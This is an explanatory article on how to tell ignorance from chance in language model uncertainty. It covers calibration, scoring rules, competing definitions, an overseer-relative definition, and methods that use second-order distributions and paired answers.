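# Telling ignorance from chance in the answers of language models

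## Two reasons a model may say fifty-fifty

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text by assigning probabilities to the words that could come next. It may spread those probabilities over several answers, or state low confidence, for different reasons. People tend to treat such answers as ones to check, though checking helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, would disappear with more knowledge. Chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, remains even for someone who has all the available information, because the outcome itself is open.

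Suppose someone asks a model whether a fair coin will land heads, and whether the first of two obscure historical figures, both of whom barely appear in its training text, was born before the second. A sensible model answers 50 per cent to both questions. A person could settle the second with a biographical dictionary, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no extra context or training data would improve on 50 per cent for a fair coin.

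Real coins come close to this ideal. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) reports 350,757 flips, of which 50.0 per cent came up heads. It also reports that a coin lands on the side it started from in 50.8 per cent of flips, so anyone who sees which face is up before the toss can do slightly better than even. The coin example here assumes that nobody sees it. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) uses the birth and death dates of 1,640 prominent people to separate familiarity with a person from knowledge of exact details, and for some ancient figures the reference data give only a year or a century. If both people in the birth question were known only to the same century, the dictionary could not answer it either, so the question assumes that both birth dates are on record.

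The difference matters to an overseer, a person who reviews a model's answers before anyone acts on them. Looking up the birth dates turns a fifty-fifty answer into a correct one, while stopping to think about the coin only delays the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) likewise recommends retrieving documents or further training where the model lacks knowledge, and declining to answer where the uncertainty cannot be reduced. The paper puts vague questions and questions with several valid answers in the second group, though other definitions do not.

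### From a prompt to a probability

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities form the model's predictive distribution. The program picks one token from it, appends the token to the text and runs the model again, as Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*. It can always take the most probable token, or it can sample one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so lower temperatures favour the most probable token more strongly.

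The whole answer to a yes-or-no question can fit in one token, so anyone with access to the probabilities can read off those of "yes" and "no" directly. Longer answers are harder to assess because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to the same question, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each answer occurs. The counts estimate a predictive distribution over answers instead of wordings.

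Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number for how spread out it is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An even two-way split has an entropy of −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. A 90/10 split has about 0.47 bits, and complete certainty has zero. The coin question and the birth question both have an entropy of exactly one bit, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on where they came from.

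The same trouble arises in ordinary prose, as Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) show in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with a probability of 5 per cent on "Finland". The low probability is a warning, because the lake is in Sweden, a fact the model could have learned. Suppose it then writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes", with 5 per cent on "lakes". This sentence is fine, and the other 95 per cent may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and other words that fit equally well. Highlighting every low-probability word would flag both "Finland" and "lakes", though only "Finland" is a mistake.

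### Perfectly calibrated, and no help

Calibration is the standard requirement for a model's probabilities. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 70 per cent, 70 per cent are correct, and the same holds at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of miscalibration. To compute it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

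Suppose a model answers 50 per cent to each of 100 coin questions and 100 birth questions of the kind above. Fifty of the coins land heads, and the names in each pair are shuffled so that the first-named person is the elder in fifty of the pairs. All 200 answers fall into one group, where the average confidence and the share of "yes" outcomes are both 0.5, so the calibration error is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated on the coins, on the births and on the two together, but nobody could tell from its answers which questions were about coins and which were about births.

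An overseer with time to check 100 of the questions would have to choose them at random. On average, 50 would be births, which the dictionary settles, and 50 would be coins, where checking wastes time. If the overseer guesses on the other 150 questions, including the coins already checked, about 125 of the 200 final answers will be right. An overseer who could tell the two kinds apart would check all 100 births and get about 150 right.

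Statisticians often prefer proper scoring rules to calibration error as a stricter test of probabilities, since a forecaster can drive calibration error towards zero just by quoting the overall average every time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define these rules exactly in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. S(P, Q) is the average reward of a forecaster who quotes the distribution P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the maximum. A forecaster then does best on average by quoting their true probability.

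The Brier score is the best-known example. In its yes-or-no form it is a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes in a 70 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for quoting 0.7. Quoting 1 raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and quoting 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The linear score instead awards the forecaster the probability placed on whatever happened. Under that rule the same forecaster would do best by quoting 100 per cent, and Gneiting and Raftery reject it as improper.

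The model's Brier penalty is 0.25 on each of the 200 questions, since 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. A rival with the dictionary would have a penalty of 0 on the births and 0.25 on the coins, for an average of 0.125. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the rival's forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated on particular outcomes. So a proper scoring rule rewards learning the facts, but the model's 0.25 doesn't show whether there was anything to learn. Meteorologists have a similar problem when they compare forecasts for different places or seasons, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons mix up how predictable the weather was with how good the forecaster was.

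A figure of 50 per cent also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n tosses the right probability for another head is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 50 per cent after one head in two tosses and also after twenty heads in forty. One further head raises the first estimate to 60 per cent but the second only to about 51. The observer is still largely ignorant of the coin's bias after two tosses, but after forty the remaining uncertainty is mostly due to chance.

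Calibration is still useful, and developers could report it more often. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results for any of them.

### Where a sign of ignorance could show up

Besides reading the token probabilities, an overseer might compare repeated answers, ask the model for its confidence, watch for an "I don't know", or examine the network's internal activity. These methods often give different results, so anyone who claims that a model "is uncertain" has to specify which one they are relying on.

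A language model produces token probabilities for every answer, whether or not anyone asks for them. In models that have had only their initial training on text, these probabilities tend to be well calibrated when the whole answer is a single token, as in a multiple-choice test. Chat models have usually been trained further to follow instructions, which often makes their calibration worse. People who use a chat product normally see only the text.

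Repeated sampling requires only the model's text output. If a model gives five different answers to the same question in ten tries, it is uncertain in some way. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing on the most common answer is a well-calibrated measure of confidence for models that have had only their initial training and that answer directly. Instruction training by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering.

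When a question is about chance, a model that gives the same answer in most samples may know the answer, or it may be bad at choosing at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to flip a coin 200 times, in separate calls, and got heads in 85 per cent of them. Those answers have an entropy of 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, even though the model can describe a fair coin correctly. Across five test distributions, the model's draws missed the target by 0.52 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible, while its written descriptions of the same distributions missed by only 0.03. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, and 10 of the models failed on all 15 when each draw was a separate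 request. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that moving to Gemini 3.0 Pro did not fix the problem.

The most direct approach is to ask the model for a percentage, but how well this works depends heavily on the model and the question. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on a multiple-choice exam. In African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities; in English, the two were about equal. Earlier comparisons disagreed about which method was better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers a reason, which is that the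 result can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

Li and colleagues found that a model's token probabilities and its stated answers can respond to different evidence about the same coin. They either showed models a record of 64 tosses or told them the coin's rate of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the token probability for the next toss followed the record fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 means following it exactly, but barely changed with the stated rate, with a slope of 0.01. When the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, the answers of the three smallest models in the study followed the stated rate more closely than the record, with slopes of at least 0.5 for the rate and 0.02 to 0.32 for the record.

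An overseer can act on an explicit "I don't know" more easily than on a percentage, but many models have had little reason to say it. Most benchmarks score it zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help the score. "I don't know" is also an honest reply to both the coin question and the birth question, so it doesn't show whether the cause is chance or ignorance, unless the model adds that a reference book would help.

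That leaves the internal activations, the numbers a network computes between prompt and output. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from them. A model's internal estimate of its accuracy may differ from the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two as separate quantities and lowers calibration error by reading the internal estimate and steering the stated confidence to match it. Such methods require access to the network itself, which outside users of a commercial model rarely have.

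### Scoring a detector

Suppose a method gives every question a score that is meant to be high for ignorance and low for chance. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ignorance question scores higher than a randomly chosen chance question. Say three birth questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three coin questions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The birth question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half. In the 200-question example, entropy gives both questions in every pair the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

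An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases counted as positive. Many studies of confidence use it to measure how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which is a different task from telling ignorance from chance. A method could do the first task very well and still confuse coins with births. AUROC also depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so a high value does not determine the score above which an overseer should step in.

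Once someone has chosen a cut-off, the detector makes yes-or-no calls, and F1 is a common way to grade them. It combines precision, the share of flagged questions that really involve ignorance, with recall, the share of all the ignorance questions that got a flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector flags 40 of the 200 questions and 30 of those are births, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.30 and its F1 is about 0.43. A detector that flags all 200 has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a higher F1, about 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish births from coins. This happens because F1 ignores the coin questions that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. An F1 score is therefore worth comparing with the score from flagging every question in the same set.

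## Where ignorance ends and chance begins

To score a detector, someone first has to label each question by whether uncertainty about its answer comes from ignorance or chance. Researchers agree on the labels for coin flips (chance) and recorded birth dates (ignorance), but they disagree on many other questions.

A common starting point is Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). It compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail (it means head).

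In the formal version, x is the question as the model receives it, and p(y | x) is the true probability of each outcome y given x. Chance is the uncertainty that remains for a forecaster who knows p exactly. Ignorance is uncertainty about p itself, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide into two kinds. Approximation uncertainty arises when the learner has too little data to find the best model in the family it searches. Model uncertainty arises when the whole family is too simple, as when a program fits straight lines to a curved relationship. More data reduces approximation uncertainty, but reducing model uncertainty requires a richer family of models.

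Many papers summarize this distinction with the rule of thumb that ignorance is reducible and chance is not. But the rule doesn't specify who must be able to reduce the ignorance, or by what means.

### Hard cases

Even a coin in the air is a matter of chance only for observers with ordinary senses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and could therefore predict how the coin lands. Some thinkers doubt that chance exists in the world at all. The statistician Bruno de Finetti wrote that "probability does not exist". According to *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"* (Costa, 2026), he meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world. Someone who agrees with de Finetti can still tell the coin from the Swahili word, but only by asking what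 people can find out.

In a 2024 essay for Nature, reprinted in Scientific American, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking people for the probability of heads before he flips a coin, and again after he has flipped it, peeked at it and covered it. Most people repeat "50–50", though reluctantly. No randomness is left after the flip, so he says that the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic. Smith, Mohamadpour and colleagues (2025) draw the same line in *No Developmental Differences in Preferences for Epistemic Versus Physical Uncertainty*, between outcomes that have not yet occurred and outcomes that have occurred but that the decision maker does not know. This distinction is easy to apply, but it's not much use to an overseer who can't check the outcome.

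Tossing a coin of unknown bias involves both ignorance and chance, as in the earlier comparison of two tosses with forty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that we can learn the bias from practice tosses only if it stays the same. If someone may swap the coin between tosses, the earlier tosses may not help predict the next one.

The definition of π fixes every digit, so a distant digit that nobody has computed involves no chance. A model that gives each of the ten possible values a probability of 10 per cent has all the data it needs and lacks only computation. A laptop can find the thousandth digit almost at once, but no existing computer could reach digit number 10¹⁰⁰.

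The outcome of next year's election is uncertain partly because of ignorance and partly because of chance, and the proportions change as the vote approaches. A poll can measure how people would vote today, but it can't measure the effect of a scandal that hasn't happened yet. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find the same mixture in the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was mainly a matter of ignorance, while whether the raid would succeed was mainly a matter of chance. Once the election votes are counted, a language model whose training data ends before the vote still lacks the result. It may treat the question as a forecast, even though an overseer can look up the answer.

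In other cases the question is ambiguous. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?", which has different answers in different countries. They cite a finding that 56 per cent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, have ambiguities like this. Even a model that could give the correct release date for every country could not determine from the question alone which one to give. The user could often, but not always, specify which one they want.

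A question with several right answers can produce just as much variety even when the model makes no mistakes. If a model randomly names one of the eight prime numbers below 20, its answers have an entropy of 3 bits, three times that of a fair coin flip, and are always right. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts such variety as aleatoric because more training would not remove it. But no later event will reveal that 13 was right and 7 was wrong, so it makes more sense to treat this variety as separate from both ignorance and chance.

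Finally, some questions have no answer, such as when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize. She won only two, and a model that spreads its probability over several years does not know this, though it is in any encyclopaedia. The birth date of an ancient poet whom no surviving source dates is harder to classify. There was a true date, so an all-knowing observer would call the model ignorant, but a person with a library could only guess.

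### A boundary that moves

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a simple classification task to show how the boundary between ignorance and chance can shift. Suppose a program has to tell two kinds of seed apart by length alone, and medium lengths occur in both kinds. For a medium seed, even the best possible program can only give probabilities, so the uncertainty is chance. Measuring the width as well may separate the two kinds completely, which would remove the uncertainty even though the seeds are the same. But a program that uses more features usually needs more examples to learn from, so adding features tends to increase ignorance as it reduces chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both terms have meaning only relative to a setting, which consists of the inputs, the possible outputs, the family of models and the probability distribution behind the data.

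Structural engineers had reached a similar view earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. They still find the labels useful, partly because they show where more work could help. They also warn that ignorance can make events depend on each other. If engineers don't know the quality of a batch of steel, the beams made from it are likely to be similarly strong or weak, and a calculation that treats their strengths as independent may badly underestimate the risk of several failing at once.

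With a chatbot, the setting can change from one message to the next. An unclear request leaves uncertainty that no amount of knowledge removes if one holds the conversation fixed at that message, but the same uncertainty is reducible if one allows a follow-up question. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes both readings as defensible.

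*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) formalizes the problem in a proof, whose construction can be retold with lamps. A hidden switch is up or down with equal probability. In room A, a lamp flashes red or green at random, regardless of the switch. In room B, the lamp is red if the switch is up and green if it is down. All the training data comes from room A, but the task is to predict the colour of the lamp in room B.

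The uncertainty is exactly one bit. More data from room A never reduces it, but one look into room B removes it. The standard measure of ignorance is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing (here the position of the switch) reduces the uncertainty about another. The whole bit is ignorance by that measure, but none of it is by the rule that ignorance is what more training data removes. Young concludes that the measure and the rule cannot both define ignorance, and proposes three categories: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from a different source would remove.

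Young also calculates how quickly each source of data reduces the ignorance. If the lamp in room B shows the wrong colour one time in ten, the ignorance starts at 0.53 bits. Ten looks into room B bring it below 0.01 bits, but data from room A never reduces it. If one training example in a million comes from room B, more training eventually reduces the ignorance, but at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 examples.

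A new piece of information can even turn chance into ignorance. If two fair coins are tossed and hidden under separate cups, looking at the first reveals nothing about the second. But once someone says whether the coins match, looking at the first also reveals the second. In Young's version of this example, the new information leaves the uncertainty about the second coin at one bit, but raises the part that counts as ignorance about the first coin from zero to the whole bit.

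### Do the definitions contradict each other?

The ICLR post lists nine schools of thought and argues that popular definitions contradict one another. Its main example is a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. The learner's ignorance is at its maximum if ignorance means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it means the number of candidates left. A third school measures how far a question lies from the training data, which the example doesn't give enough information to determine.

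The post describes a similar dispute over chance. When a program fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data it gets. Researchers who define chance as the error of the best model in the chosen family count this error as chance, while those who would allow a different family count it as ignorance.

These conflicts are real, but the one in the two-candidate case arises partly because the two methods measure different things. Counting candidates measures how much the learner has already ruled out, while disagreement measures how much this prediction would gain from ruling out one more. An overseer deciding whether to investigate needs the second figure, and in the example investigating would remove all the uncertainty. A more practical objection is that estimates of ignorance and chance often rise and fall together. The post cites an experiment on twelve methods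 in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that both put every case in the same order.

*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) traces much of the confusion to the usual terms, which merge the question of where uncertainty comes from with the question of whether anyone can reduce it. For example, people who label training examples may disagree because their instructions are vague. That uncertainty comes from the data, so it would normally count as aleatoric, but clearer instructions would reduce it.

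Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that two numbers, one for ignorance and one for chance, are too few for an agent that talks to people. The agent can't tell from a high ignorance score whether to search for a document or ask the user what they meant. They would rather the agent state which answers are possible, why it can't decide between them and what would help. They accept that numbers work better when the output goes to another program, which can apply a threshold to them.

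They also discuss the reply that the old terms are still useful, and largely agree with it. The distinction helps in choosing which examples to train on next, as long as authors define what they mean. It can be useful even though it is relative to a setting, just as speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) supports part of this reply. Once one specifies how the training data arises, the uncertainty of any prediction method divides into a reducible and an irreducible part. The paper nevertheless proposes dropping the two terms and starting from the decision someone has to make.

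Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some data or other. But working systems often rely on the narrower meaning. A program that responds to high ignorance by collecting more of the same data will keep sending people back to room A.

### Labels in current papers

Recent papers on language models use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" in ways that a reader could easily misunderstand. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between two wordings of the same answer as epistemic if one compares the words and aleatoric if one compares the meanings. But a model's choice between "10 cents" and "$0.10" doesn't depend on a fact it lacks or an event that hasn't happened yet.

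The label matters more in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They train a model to state its confidence in each answer, then call a wrong answer "epistemic" if its confidence is above 0.5 and "aleatoric" if it is 0.5 or lower. (In a second procedure, another language model assigns the labels from the reasoning text and ignores the stated confidence.) The share of errors labelled "epistemic" fell from 92.4 per cent before training to 34.9 per cent afterwards, when the other 65.1 per cent were "aleatoric".

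The model's accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent, although in the usual sense of the words this result would mean that it had lost most of its ignorance. Most of the questions have an answer on record, so most of its mistakes were presumably still due to missing knowledge. The training did usefully make the model less sure of those mistakes. But an overseer who took "aleatoric" to mean that checking was pointless would skip nearly two thirds of the errors, including many that a search could correct. Guo and colleagues treat low confidence as a reason to search for documents.

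### A definition for overseers

For oversight, it is natural to define ignorance relative to the person or system that could step in. **Ignorance is then the part of the uncertainty that the available overseer or tools could resolve before the decision is due.** Young's argument requires listing the permitted ways to get information, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends measuring uncertainty by the loss it causes in a decision. Together they suggest a formula.

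Let A be the set of steps an overseer can take in time, such as searching, running a program, asking the user or doing nothing. Let L₀ be the average penalty of the model's answers to questions of a given kind, under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and let L(a) be the average penalty after step a. Then

ignorance = L₀ − min L(a), and chance = min L(a),

where the minimum is over all the steps in A. Ignorance can't be negative, because the overseer can always do nothing, and an extra step on the list can increase it but never reduce it.

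In the earlier example with 200 questions, the Brier penalty for the births comes entirely from ignorance, because looking up the answers in a dictionary removes it, and the penalty for the coins comes entirely from chance. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, a long run of practice tosses lowers the average penalty from 0.25 to about 0.167, so about a third of the original penalty comes from ignorance.

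The hard cases now depend on practical details. The table assumes an overseer with a computer, an internet connection and a way to contact the user.

| Case | What could settle it | Ignorance for this overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in the air | Waiting for it to land | Only if the decision can wait |
| Coin under a hand | Lifting the hand | Yes, if the overseer may do so |
| Coin of unknown bias | Practice tosses, for the bias only | In part |
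| Digit of π | Computation | Yes for early digits, no for very remote ones |
| Next year's election | Polls now, the count later | In part |
| Ambiguous question | Asking the user | Yes, if the user knows |
| Several right answers | Nothing needs settling | No |
| Curie's third Nobel Prize | An encyclopaedia | Yes |
| Ancient poet's lost birth date | Nothing available | No |

"Chance" is a loose name for the remaining uncertainty, because it includes lost facts and impossible computations as well as outcomes that are still undecided. When a question has several right answers, the penalty also has to count each of them as correct, or harmless variation among them would look like uncertainty.

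The formula covers confident errors. If a model gives 99 per cent to the wrong one of two answers, its penalty is 0.98, and consulting a dictionary can reduce that to zero. But the entropy of the model's answer is only 0.08 bits, so the overseer would have no reason, from the probabilities alone, to consult one.

The definition leaves out the cause of the uncertainty. A missing fact and an unclear question can both count as ignorance, though the first is resolved by searching and the second by asking the user. The definition also leaves out the effort each step takes, so it makes no distinction between a week in an archive and a quick search if both meet the deadline.

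Ignorance in this sense depends on the overseer as well as the model. The same answer can reflect ignorance for an overseer with a medical database and chance for one without, so a detector built for the first may mislead the second. What overseers can do also changes over time. Liang and colleagues mention that researchers used language models to find counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Before then, no overseer could have looked up that the conjecture was false.

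People may also want to make a decision themselves when there is nothing more to learn. If an operation has a known 50 per cent chance of success, a doctor can't predict the outcome any better by searching further, but the patient still has to decide whether to have the operation.

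## Why a single probability hides the difference, and how pairs of answers reveal it

Ideally, an overseer could read the amount of ignorance directly off a model's probabilities. This fails for the coin question and the birth question, which both get 50 per cent, and a short argument suggests that the failure is general:

1. Training rewards a model for giving the best single probability to each possible answer.
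2. That probability is an average over everything that might be true, as far as the model can tell.
3. Different states of knowledge can have the same average.

If all three are right, the average can't show which state of knowledge produced it.

Initial training rewards probabilities in this way. The penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so it rewards the most accurate probabilities the model can give from the text so far. Later chat training uses other rewards, but it doesn't add a second number that would separate ignorance from chance.

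The averaging follows from the penalty. Suppose the answer to a question is yes with a true probability p, and the model can't work out p. If it quotes q, its expected penalty is

−p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q),

where p̄ is the average of the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each one is. Nothing else about those values appears in the formula, and the penalty is lowest at q = p̄. The best answer is therefore the same whether the possible values lie close together or far apart.

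*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes the same averaging without mentioning beliefs. A calibrated model may assign heads a probability of 50 per cent because it recognizes a fair coin, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. In the second case, it averages over inputs that a better model could distinguish.

The argument holds, but it applies only to the number by itself. An overseer who also reads the question can usually see that it's about a coin. Even alone, the number limits how much ignorance there can be. A calibrated answer of 90 per cent has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so at most 0.47 bits can come from ignorance. At 50 per cent the limit is one bit.

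More training data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a program that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. If it assigns a probability of 50 per cent to a large group of scans that it can't tell apart, every scan may be a borderline case, or half may clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not. If each scan comes with one label and no scan appears twice, half of the labels will be "yes" in either case, so the data look the same.

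### Distributions over probabilities

A second-order distribution assigns weights to the possible values of p, so it can express what their average leaves out. For a coin known to be fair, all the weight is on p = ½. For the birth question, half is on p = 0 and half on p = 1, because the answer is already fixed but unknown. For a coin whose bias is completely unknown, the weight is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

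Entropy then splits into two parts:

H(Y | x) = E[H(Y | x, θ)] + I(Y; θ | x)

Here x is the question, Y is the answer, and θ is whatever determines the true probabilities, such as the bias of the coin or the two birth dates. The left side is the entropy of the model's prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy that would remain after learning θ, and it measures chance. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and θ, and it measures ignorance. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) gives the standard version in Bayesian machine learning, where θ stands for the model's parameters and the average is taken over all parameter values that the training data leave plausible.

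| | Known fair coin | Birth question | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible values of p | ½ | 0 or 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Prediction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Chance | 1 bit | 0 bits | about 0.72 bits |
| Ignorance | 0 bits | 1 bit | about 0.28 bits |

For the coin of unknown bias, the average entropy over all possible biases is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The remaining 0.28 bits of the total 1 bit come from ignorance. Under the Brier score, ignorance accounted for a third of the penalty on this coin, so its share depends slightly on the measure.

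### Why single outcomes can't teach it

Since 2018, several research groups have tried to train networks to output a second-order distribution directly. This requires a loss function that compares the distribution with the outcome, and the simplest one averages an ordinary penalty over the distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that this loss function always rewards a network for appearing certain of the probability.

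Under the Brier score, for example, a network that reports an even spread over all biases for a coin it knows nothing about receives an average penalty of 1/3. If it put all its weight on p = ½, as though it knew the coin was fair, the penalty would be only 1/4. The faithful report adds 1/12 to the penalty, which is the variance of the distribution. On the birth question, the extra penalty is 1/4. The network can always avoid the extra penalty by shrinking its distribution to a single point, however little data it has. After one toss that lands heads, the best report under this loss is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

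Some methods therefore add a penalty for distributions that are too concentrated, with a setting λ that controls its strength. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the ignorance that the best report would express, on a scale from 0 for full certainty to 9.97 for an even spread. After ten tosses, the ignorance was 0.00 with λ at 0.00001, 7.38 with λ at 0.1 and 9.96 with λ at 10. More data lowered the two higher figures, but after 100,000 tosses they were still 1.58 and 4.87. So two developers with the same data could get very different amounts of ignorance by choosing different values of λ.

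These results left open whether a cleverer loss would work, but none can strictly reward every forecaster for describing their own state of knowledge. The outcome is only a yes or a no, so the expected score of any report depends only on the average of the forecaster's beliefs. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about two birth dates therefore expect the same score from every report they could make, and any report that is best for one is also best for the other. Applying the Brier score to the average alone never penalizes an accurate report, but it gives every report with the same average the same score.

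Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, also conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper scoring rule for second-order distributions. They argue that this is because checking a distribution over probabilities would require a sample of true probabilities, and the data contain only outcomes. They suggest that learning about ignorance has to be Bayesian, which means starting from a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before seeing any data. The prior then influences how much ignorance the model reports.

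Tests that use single outcomes have the same weakness. Hoarau proposes checking whether, among all questions that receive the same second-order distribution, the share of yes outcomes matches the distribution's average. He proves that when a model passes, the spread of its distributions contains no information about the outcome beyond the average, so the test can't confirm that the reported ignorance is real. In the earlier example with 100 coins and 100 births, a model could describe every coin as a fixed unknown fact and every birth as a 50/50 chance event, and it would still pass because half of the outcomes in each group are yes.

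In *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica asks how anyone can argue for reporting ignorance when the main goal is to minimize loss, and suggests that it helps with communicating beliefs and debugging. A more direct reason is that reporting ignorance reduces the loss once an overseer can act on it. In the 200-question example, knowing which questions to look up raised the number of right answers from about 125 to about 150.

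### Asking for a second answer

The X-ray problem becomes easy if two doctors label each scan independently. The four possible pairs of labels (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no) are equally common when every scan is borderline, but the doctors always agree when every scan is clear to them.

Among questions that a model can't tell apart, the share with two yes answers is the average of p², where p is each question's true probability of a yes. If the first answer gave no information about the second, the share would be p̄², the square of the average p. The difference is the variance of p, which is zero only when all the questions have the same true probability. This variance is also the part of the Brier penalty due to ignorance, which someone who learned p exactly would avoid.

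Johnson and colleagues built a training method on this idea. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers drawn independently from the same source, and the model learns to predict both in the usual way. The first answer is available to the model when it predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material.

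After training, the method no longer needs a second person. The program scores one of the model's own answers, y, twice. It records the probability of y given the prompt alone, p(y | x), and then the probability of y when the prompt is followed by y as the first answer, p(y | y, x). Two simple formulas turn these into measures of ignorance and of confidence:

variance = p(y | x) × [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

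confidence = p(y | x) / p(y | y, x)

| | Known fair coin | Birth question | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes or heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability after seeing one | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Variance | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

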